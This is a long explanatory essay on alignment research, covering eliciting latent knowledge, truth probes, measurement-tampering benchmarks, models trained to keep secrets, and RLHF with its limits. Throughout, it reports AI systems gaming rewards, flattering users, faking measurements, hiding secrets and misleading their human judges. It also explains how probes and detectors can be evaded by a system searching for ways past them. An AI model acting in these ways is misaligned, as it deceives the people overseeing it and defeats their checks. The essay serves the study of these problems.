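Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the predictor what is really happening. If people could get an honest "no" when they ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. The researchers therefore add a second output to the network, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. People train the reporter on easy cases, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it will also answer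 honestly when they don't know what happened. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that into words.

However, two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer whether or not people should believe it.

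Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A direct translator would search the coordinates for the diamond and name the place. A human simulator would ignore the coordinates, see a diamond in the predicted video and answer that it was in the vault. In the easy cases both reporters are always right, so they get the same training score, and nobody can predict which one training will produce. If people sometimes mislabel the easy cases, the human simulator even scores higher, because it copies their mistakes. Developers with a human simulator would again be rewarding the SmartVault for fooling them.

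Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" to mean finding human concepts in a model that represents the world in other terms. They regard it as a crucial part of ELK.

### The forecast for 2022

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving the problem or understanding clearly why it is hard. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), called ELK "currently unsolved in the worst case", because ARC could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of. ARC offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for a good strategy. In an early round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid eight of them a total of $70,000. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth a total of $274,000.

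ARC tested proposals by looking for counterexamples, much as it tested its own ideas. In one post, an ARC researcher restated approaches that four people had suggested and described one or two cases in which each would fail. The contest therefore produced ideas and objections but no measurements.

Nobody had solved ELK in the worst case by the end of 2022, and nobody has since. It is harder to say whether ARC gained a clear sense of the difficulty, because the forecast didn't specify what would count. In November 2022, Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output when the model has produced it in an unusual way and so would avoid the need to get an answer from the model. ARC also began trying to formalise the presumption of independence, the practice of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. This change of direction within a year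 suggests that the problem was harder than ARC had hoped, though it doesn't show that it is unsolvable.

### Reading a model's internal states

Other researchers took a more direct approach by training small classifiers, called probes, on a language model's activations. These are the numbers that each layer produces when the model processes a sentence. Most probes in these studies are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. The total can serve as a score for how likely a statement is to be true, so a probe is a very simple kind of reporter.

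Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (all except 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

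In December 2022, a year after the ELK report, Collin Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search, a way to train a probe without telling it which statements are true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) explains that the probe is trained to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about one. The training objective also rewards confidence, because a probe could otherwise be perfectly consistent by always answering 0.5. This tested the assumption that a model's activations contain a usable record of what is true. The method was attractive for ELK because the probe never sees people's labels, so their mistakes can't mislead it.

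Consistency is a weak requirement. Suppose each question comes with a remark about what some professor believes. A probe that tracks the professor's opinion will confidently give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so it meets the requirement as easily as a probe that tracks the truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy it, and that in practice the method tends to find whichever feature is most prominent. This is a serious problem for ELK, because a human simulator also reports what somebody believes.

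The method also needs some labels after all, because the probe's scores don't show which end of the scale means "true". Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Fabien Roger that some probes with random weights scored well once labelled examples were used to decide which end meant "true".

### Tampering with the measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), published by Redwood Research in August 2023, twenty months after the ELK report, introduced a dataset based on the report's vault example. It consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements then check the list for something shiny, something hard and the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, which passes the hardness check.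 The protector has already altered the code behind the other two checks, so all three measurements come back positive even though the diamond is gone.

The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of the real diamond. They trained on a trusted set of simple programs, in which the measurements were always right, and an untrusted set, in which they were sometimes wrong. The detector was never given the true answer for the untrusted set. They scored each detector by AUROC on cases where every measurement was positive, so a detector that only predicted the measurements would do badly.

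Roger and colleagues built three other datasets with the same structure. One consists of stories about an AI that has to make a profit but may deceive its auditor instead. In another, the task is to judge whether a passage of text meets a condition, when other edits can fake the signs that it does. In the last, it is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct. For example, a function that is supposed to add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

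The most successful technique used cases where the measurements disagreed, which probably meant that something had interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then tested whether it also recognised tampering that had falsified every measurement. On the vault programs, this and three other techniques beat simple baselines, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. On the stories, the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect. A probe trained only on trusted cases scored below 0.5 there, so it tended to rank fake successes above real ones. No technique did much better than the simple baselines at finding incorrect programs.

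In an accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers argue that tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden knowledge because failed attempts leave traces. For example, if an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the videos will disagree. The researchers call this argument speculative, and it requires several good measurements of the outcome. A later reviewer of the post doubted that anyone could construct these for most of the important tasks people will want AI to do.

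The same reviewer had found the benchmark useful but was disappointed by how little other researchers had used it. The paper had only two citations when the reviewer checked, and the reviewer had seen no work on the forum LessWrong that used the datasets directly. One commenter had released a trained model to help others replicate the results. The reviewer thought that submitting the paper to a machine learning conference and simplifying some of the datasets would probably have helped.

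A short lag to the first test can therefore be misleading, because validation requires repeated success and nobody may follow up the first test. Weak models don't explain the lack of follow-up, since models were already good enough for these experiments, the largest of which used a model with seven billion parameters.

### Quirky models

Mallen and colleagues published their experiments in December 2023, two years after the ELK report. One of the colleagues, Nora Belrose, had criticised pre-GPT-3 alignment theory that same year. The team fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for instance, the models accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The team fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 of these "quirky"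 models.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to recognise either. This resembles the choice between the two reporters, except that the bad option here is to copy the model's output. On Bob's questions the two answers differ, and probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct one. Probes on later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. To avoid this, the researchers chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. This method doesn't require the answers to Bob's questions.

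To summarise the results, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovered:

recovered share = (probe's AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on Alice's correct ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

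Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in this harder test. It recovered only 15% when the researchers trained it on every question, although being able to do this without labels was supposed to be its advantage. Encouragingly, it rarely copied the model's output, and Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a method that keeps this property but learns from labels.

They also tried anomaly detection, which Christiano had proposed a year earlier. Their best detectors, given only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behaviour, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. This shows that detecting abnormal behaviour in a model can be easier than extracting the answer it knows. But the fine-tuning had given the model two sharply different behaviours, and a model that gradually became less truthful might be harder to catch.

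Other researchers have since used the quirky models, though not always in the same form. *MechELK* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,200 factual questions, whereas the original had twelve datasets, so its results may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

### Models that keep secrets

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained twenty models to play a game like Taboo. Each model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, even when the player guessed correctly. The training conversations never contained the word, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

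The researchers tried to recover the word in several ways. One method, the logit lens, takes the activations at a middle layer and shows which words the network would rank highest if it stopped there. Given ten conversations and five guesses in each, it found the word at least once for 75% of the models. Asking with manipulative prompts worked for 17.5%. The most successful method, which needed no access to the model's internals, had a second language model read the hints and guess the word. It succeeded for 95% of the models with one guess per conversation. Cywiński and colleagues put little weight on this result, since a model concealing a harmful aim would not give hints about it.

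Their October 2025 follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, included subtler secrets. One kind of model assumed the user's gender when giving advice but denied knowing it. Another followed coded instructions that it refused to reveal. A smaller model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret using evidence from each technique. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with these two kinds of model when the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish. Techniques that examined the model's activations again helped less than the best techniques that used only text.

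Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of the secret. But the SmartVault predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video, so methods that look inside a model may be more useful for ELK than this comparison suggests. Tricks like finishing a sentence may be less useful, because they work on a model that has learned to withhold an answer. A human simulator isn't withholding anything, so finishing its sentence for it would only produce the same human guess.

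The October paper also contains a warning about artificial tests. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained some models only on material related to the secret. This left unusually strong traces in the activations, which made the internal techniques look unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. They fixed this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

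### New tests in 2026

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this problem by studying Chinese models that already censor some subjects, so the researchers did not have to train them to conceal information. They also reproduced an earlier deception probe on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The probe caught about 87% of deceptive answers in a role-playing dataset, with a false alarm rate of 1% on ordinary conversations.

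A model may also fail to express what it knows even when it hasn't been trained to hide it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a test where half the correct answers were "no". Its accuracy was 50%, but a probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.964. A baseline that used only the wording of the questions reached an AUROC of 0.76, so the probe was using something the model had worked out.

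*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) looks separately at whether a model represents a mathematics problem as solvable and whether it will say so. Probes could read both from the activations, where the model represented them in different directions. This is encouraging for efforts to separate what a model knows from what it says, but in every model, probes could read what it would say more easily than what it knew.

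In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues tried to train a model to give better answers instead of reading the answers from its activations. They labeled each training example with a description of whoever was judging it, including the judge's faults. After training, they described a judge without those faults and checked whether the model behaved accordingly. They presented the method as a way to use what a model already knows about ideal evaluation.

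One of their two experiments used one-digit addition. They varied the reward for agreeing with a user's wrong answer and used the label to show the model how suggestible the judge was. When the label described a judge who was not suggestible at all, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. These are averages over nine runs, though, and in three of them the method failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree. In the other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted writing. It was even-handed in 64.8% of cases with the method and 49.8% without it, compared with 82.0% before this training.

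This is the closest thing here to a training test, and it came four years and eight months after the ELK report. It was very small, and a model that can add single digits has no knowledge that its judges lack. The label is also ambiguous in a way that matters for ELK, because a model told to satisfy a perfect judge might report either the truth or what an exceptionally careful person would conclude from the same evidence.

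### Facts that nobody can look up

Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test probes on questions too hard for human experts, because they would have no correct answers to compare the results with. This limitation is particularly awkward for ELK, because a direct translator and a human simulator differ where the best-informed people are wrong. The researchers know the answer to every question in these benchmarks, so a reporter that simulated them would get a perfect score. A good score can show that a reporter does more than repeat the model's output or, in the tampering benchmark, the measurements, but it can't show that the reporter would be right where the best-informed people are wrong.

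Researchers can test part of this by training a reporter on labels from people who know less than the model, then scoring its answers with help from experts who know more. A reporter that does better than its labellers isn't simply simulating them, but it might still be simulating the experts, whose opinions appear in language models' training text.

The benchmarks also use human concepts, such as sums, capital cities and whether a review is favourable. Models trained on human writing have had ample opportunity to learn these concepts, which may be why a simple weighted sum of activations can pick them out. The results are therefore encouraging evidence about today's language models, but much weaker evidence about the case ontology identification addresses, in which a predictor represents a vault in terms people have never used.

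Even a very accurate reporter might fail once a system searches for plans that get past it. Suppose a reporter detects 99% of tampering, and the SmartVault considers a thousand plans that would produce a convincing fake video. About ten of those plans would go undetected. If their videos look better than anything the system could achieve without tampering, the search will choose one of the ten. The probe and tampering studies measure average performance on a fixed set of questions, which doesn't show how a reporter would perform against such a search. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their datasets instead of training an AI to do it, so their detectors were never tested against a system that searched for ways past them.

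## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, tested at once and in products within five years

The experiments on eliciting latent knowledge rarely tested a detector against a system that was searching for ways past it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) includes such a search in every training run, because the model tries different outputs and shifts towards whatever earns the most reward. Christiano and colleagues tested the method in the June 2017 paper that gave it its modern form, and OpenAI was using it in products less than five years later. Researchers took much longer to test whether the method still works when a model can fool the people who judge it.

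### How the method works

Training has three steps, which developers can repeat or run side by side:

1. The model produces two outputs, and a person says which is better.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. The first model, usually called the policy, learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each output a score, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a prediction about which output the person will choose:

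P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. The scores move more if the person chooses B than if they choose A, because B was less expected. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

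The method uses comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them on an absolute scale. The separate reward model also saves a great deal of human time. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, more than people could watch, but a reward model trained on human comparisons from a small sample can score all of it.

With language models, researchers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this reward:

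R = r − β log(π ÷ ρ)

Here π is the probability the policy gives an output, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training raises the probability of a sentence from 1% to 4%, the logarithm of π/ρ is about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.14. The penalty keeps the text readable and similar to the text the reward model learned from. Without it, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment wrote ungrammatical strings of words such as "love", "easily" and "instantly".

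### Earlier work with human trainers

Researchers were training agents with human feedback years before the 2017 paper. In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a framework that learns a reward function from a person's feedback, as RLHF does, but its tasks were simple enough for an agent to master fairly quickly. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues had people train the controller of an artificial limb. Their system learned only during sessions in which the trainer gave feedback, which would be impractical for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours to learn.

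In 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues were already training systems on comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, though in their experiments a computer model, rather than a person, judged the comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers outside robotics had also fitted scores to comparisons to rank search results, sometimes treating users' clicks as the feedback.

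Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. Earlier work on human feedback partly explains why they could run a training test in their first paper.

### Games and simulated robots

The 2017 experiments used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about a task, then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of human time. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

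On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real score. Human feedback was usually a little less effective than comparisons that a program generated from the real score. It did better on one task, making a four-legged robot walk, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright.

Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's real score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run.

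The researchers then tried behaviours for which no score existed, and judged the clips themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300.

These were strong results for a first paper. On the standard tasks, the researchers could use the real score as an independent check on whether an agent that pleased its judges was also playing well. Such a check became much harder to get when the method moved to language.

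### From summaries to ChatGPT

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. They asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage from a novel. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for cheerful writing and 86% of the time for vivid description.

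Summaries were a less convincing success. After the model was trained on 60,000 human choices, people preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time. But the model had copied 98% of the sentences in its news summaries straight from the articles. When the researchers compared it with a program that simply copied the first three sentences of each article, people preferred the program 60% of the time. The instructions had told people to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a person in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. The researchers did find 29 out of 30 of the model's summaries accurate, compared with 19 out of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries.

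A year later, Stiennon and colleagues took more care over the judging, giving people detailed instructions and regular feedback. These judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such summaries beat them 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, but a larger RLHF model still won about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for length.

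Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to the wide range of requests OpenAI's customers made. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to that GPT-3. Training the large version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

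The paper appeared in March 2022, four years and nine months after the Atari experiments, and customers were already using such models by then. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. A year later, *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023) surveyed the chatbot's open-source rivals.

### What people's preferences could show

The main InstructGPT results show that people liked the answers. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked them about as much as those who had, so the model had not just learned the quirks of one small group. But human preference was both the training signal and the main measure of success. Ziegler and colleagues had called this "perilous" in 2019, because a model can score well by exploiting peculiarities of the labelling process.

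Ouyang and colleagues also ran tests that did not depend on which answers people preferred. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People's preferences therefore contained a good deal of information about truth on these tasks, where a careful reader can often spot a made-up claim by checking it against the text.

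The tests did not cover superhuman systems, for which researchers want scalable oversight. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that by working on current systems they were "not directly facing" problems specific to superhuman ones. They thought the work was still worthwhile because it showed them what worked, and they noted that debate and amplification were among the proposals that would use RLHF as a component.

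### Too much optimisation

A policy can exploit cases where the reward model mispredicts what human raters approve of, and cases where the raters approve of something incorrect.

Researchers found early that the reward model could diverge from its judges' preferences. When Christiano and colleagues (2017) collected feedback only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Seventeen months later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined the problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the nine games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual score collapsed.

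Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. If people keep comparing clips during training, they can mark down a new trick as soon as the agent starts using it. This is good evidence for a practical remedy, but the remedy depends on the judge recognising the trick. In most of these experiments, a program that knew the real score stood in for the person, so the agent could not fool it.

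The same thing happened with language. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, allowing some to move much further from the starting model than others. A little optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores rose as human approval fell. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect, called overoptimisation, in more detail in 2022, using a large reward model in place of people so that they could measure the "true" score cheaply.

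Developers can manage overoptimisation by strengthening the penalty, collecting new comparisons or stopping training earlier. These measures don't help much when the people judging outputs can't recognise a bad one.

### Flattery and convincing errors

InstructGPT learned some habits from the contractors who rated its outputs. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged so much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

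Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, can arise in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, wordy or sycophantic. It also cites a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and others in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic.

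The method's mathematics shows how it can amplify a mild human bias. Suppose people choose a flattering wrong answer over a blunt correct one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score the flattering answer about 0.41 higher. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 will give the flattering one about 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction.

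Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, while their human judges had three minutes to evaluate an answer and ten minutes for a program. They measured how often judges approved of outputs that were wrong:

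| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain why they approved faulty ones.

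Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors with a probe like those in the work on latent knowledge. A similar probe had detected bad code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Their probe did little better than chance on the models that had become misleading through RLHF. If this result holds, a probe's success on deliberately dishonest models is weaker evidence than one might hope that it will catch errors that arise during ordinary training.

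However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the code may explain much of the effect. For example, the code cut short about 35% of the programming prompts. A model that can't see the whole problem has little chance of learning to solve it, but it can still learn to be persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reran one experiment, the question task with the general reward model. When they used a newer model and made small corrections, the reward hacking disappeared, though the model still learned little of use. After they fixed two further bugs, RLHF appeared to make the answers much more accurate.

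Wen and colleagues had checked their setup by rewarding correct answers directly, and they took the resulting improvement in correctness as a sign that the training worked. That check doesn't rule out the bugs, and the failed replication leaves their main question-answering result in serious doubt. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment. It is also weaker evidence about RLHF, because it rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human judgment.

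In the forum version of their post, the critics say they are not questioning the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. A model probably responds less to that incentive when it can easily earn approval by being right, and fixing the bugs made correct answers easier to learn. When a problem is too hard for the model, or the judge wouldn't recognise the correct answer, persuasion may again be the easier way to earn reward.

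### Two claims with different waits

The easy claim behind RLHF is that people can train a model to do things they recognise as good. Researchers tested it almost immediately, and within five years it had passed repeated training tests on games, summaries and customers' requests, which amounts to validation for ordinary tasks like these.

The hard claim is that the method keeps producing correct answers when its judges can't reliably tell whether the answers are correct. Seven years and three months after the 2017 paper, Wen and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of RLHF unintentionally teaching models to mislead people. Even then, the judges were short of time, and the models had only seven billion parameters and were probably no more knowledgeable than the judges.

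The August 2026 debate experiment came closer to testing the hard claim, because in its RLAIF baseline a model surpassed its judge and then exploited it, though that judge was another model. If this counts as the first proper test, RLHF's lag is nine years and two months, almost a year longer than debate's lag to the same experiment.

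## Why some methods were tested years later than others

The table gives the lags for all four methods, counted from each method's main paper. RLHF has two figures for its training test because the waits for its easy and hard claims differed so much.

| Method | Proposed | Toy demonstration | Assumption test | Training test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | Skipped | Skipped | No wait (easy claim); 9 years 2 months (hard claim) |
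| Debate | May 2018 | No wait | About 2½ years | 5½ years (partial); 8 years 3 months (full) |
| Amplification | October 2018 | No wait | Almost no wait | Almost 3 years (partial); no test of the complete loop after 8 years |
| ELK | December 2021 | No procedure to run | 1 year | 4 years 8 months (very small) |

Debate, amplification and ELK all had an assumption test within about two and a half years. The long waits were for training tests.

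### Weak models, and people who can stand in for them

The obvious explanation is that models were too weak. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that unrestricted dialogue systems were far from human performance and hard to evaluate, so they tried debate on images first. Most alignment research programmes began before researchers had access to models that could outdo people at "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, where no simple rule can score the answer. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, said in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that such models were unavailable to researchers until about 2019.

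The availability of capable models explains much of the variation in the table. ELK was proposed last, when large language models already existed, and a related experiment followed within a year. Debate needed models that could argue coherently. In late 2023, copies of GPT-4 still seemed to be poor debaters, and Anthropic's early attempt at debate training dates from about the same time. The lack of capable models seems to explain most of debate's five-and-a-half-year wait.

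Testing the assumptions behind debate didn't have to wait for stronger models, because people can play the debaters. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers should run debates with two human debaters and a human judge instead of waiting for machine learning to improve. They adapted the idea from "Wizard of Oz" studies of human–computer interaction, in which a person secretly plays the machine, though they saw no need for secrecy. For such an experiment to work, the experimenters have to know the right answer, and the wrong one has to sound plausible. The judge also needs some facts to check, because a judge learns nothing from two people arguing about a coin toss that only they saw.

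Irving and Askell tried debate informally with questions from theoretical computer science, letting the debaters point to short snippets of Wikipedia. In one debate, even the layperson judge who was there throughout sided with the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater never corrected the mistake because they didn't know what the judge was thinking. Irving and Askell didn't need a language model to find this problem, and in the next debate they let a judge ask questions.

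Human debaters are imperfect substitutes for models, though. In the game about a hidden photograph, a judge can ask each side to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar will struggle to invent details that fast, but a fluent model might not. People also can't practise over as many debates as a model goes through in training. Human experiments can therefore test judges and rules, but they reveal little about what training does to debaters.

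OpenAI's human debates did not produce their main findings until 2020. A shortage of suitable staff may be part of the reason. Irving and Askell thought that most safety researchers knew machine learning but lacked the background to design careful experiments on people. They announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists for this work. Ought started similar experiments on amplification almost immediately. ELK concerns what a trained network has registered, so people can't stand in for the model, but researchers could study existing networks.

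### When nobody has the answers

Tests of scalable oversight are also difficult to score, because researchers want these methods for questions whose answers they don't know. Irving and Askell pointed out that if researchers had another source of truth, they could train on it directly. RLHF avoided this problem in 2017 because researchers could measure performance by the built-in score of each Atari game.

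Cotra's remedy is an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task where the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end. In her example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice, and doctors then check it. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in with superhuman AI, except that experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

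*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports on a simplified version run at Anthropic the following year. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Others were about long passages from QuALITY, and the five-minute limit was too short for participants to read the passage in full.

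On MMLU, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the chatbot, while the chatbot's best score without them was 66%. On QuALITY, they averaged 49% alone and 77% with the chatbot, and its best score without them was 67%. Experts score about 90% on MMLU, according to published estimates, and people with unlimited time score about 94% on QuALITY. Talking to the model, the simplest possible method, closed a good part of the gap between the participants' scores alone and these higher scores.

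The experiment was small and relaxed the design in several ways. Participants could not retrain the model, and they saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody overseeing a superhuman system would. The results come from four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had beaten the model unaided. Participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. In a full sandwiching experiment, the non-experts have to decide for themselves when the model is reliable enough, so this overconfidence could make them stop too early.

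Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for some of the gain. Participants were less likely to answer MMLU questions correctly when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot. They may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest.

Suppose a person knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the others from four options, scoring about 55. A model that is right 60% of the time on every kind of question scores 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the remaining 60, the pair scores 40 + 36 = 76. This rough estimate is close to what Bowman and colleagues found, even though the person in the example never evaluates an argument. The pair's advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person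 knows.

In their experiments, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Neither of the simple methods they tried had an overall advantage. Reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second study, doing research online made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were false. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a related limit. Human raters were more accurate than a model only in the minority of cases where the model had low confidence.

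Sandwiching also needs tasks on which experts are still better than the model, and there will be fewer of these as models improve. Cotra hoped that a technique that worked for several groups of people, at different levels of ability, would keep working after the model passed the best of them. This extrapolation is reasonable, but it assumes nothing important changes at that point. The design remains in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software but lack the expertise to specify it fully or check the result.

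Nobody has validated any of the four methods on questions beyond human ability because nobody has the answers to those questions. That doesn't explain why ELK had a test after one year while debate's first training experiment came after more than five. Kenton and colleagues used competition mathematics in the August 2026 debate experiment, and people had answers to competition problems long before 2018, but they didn't have a model that could argue about them.

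### Training costs and commercial demand

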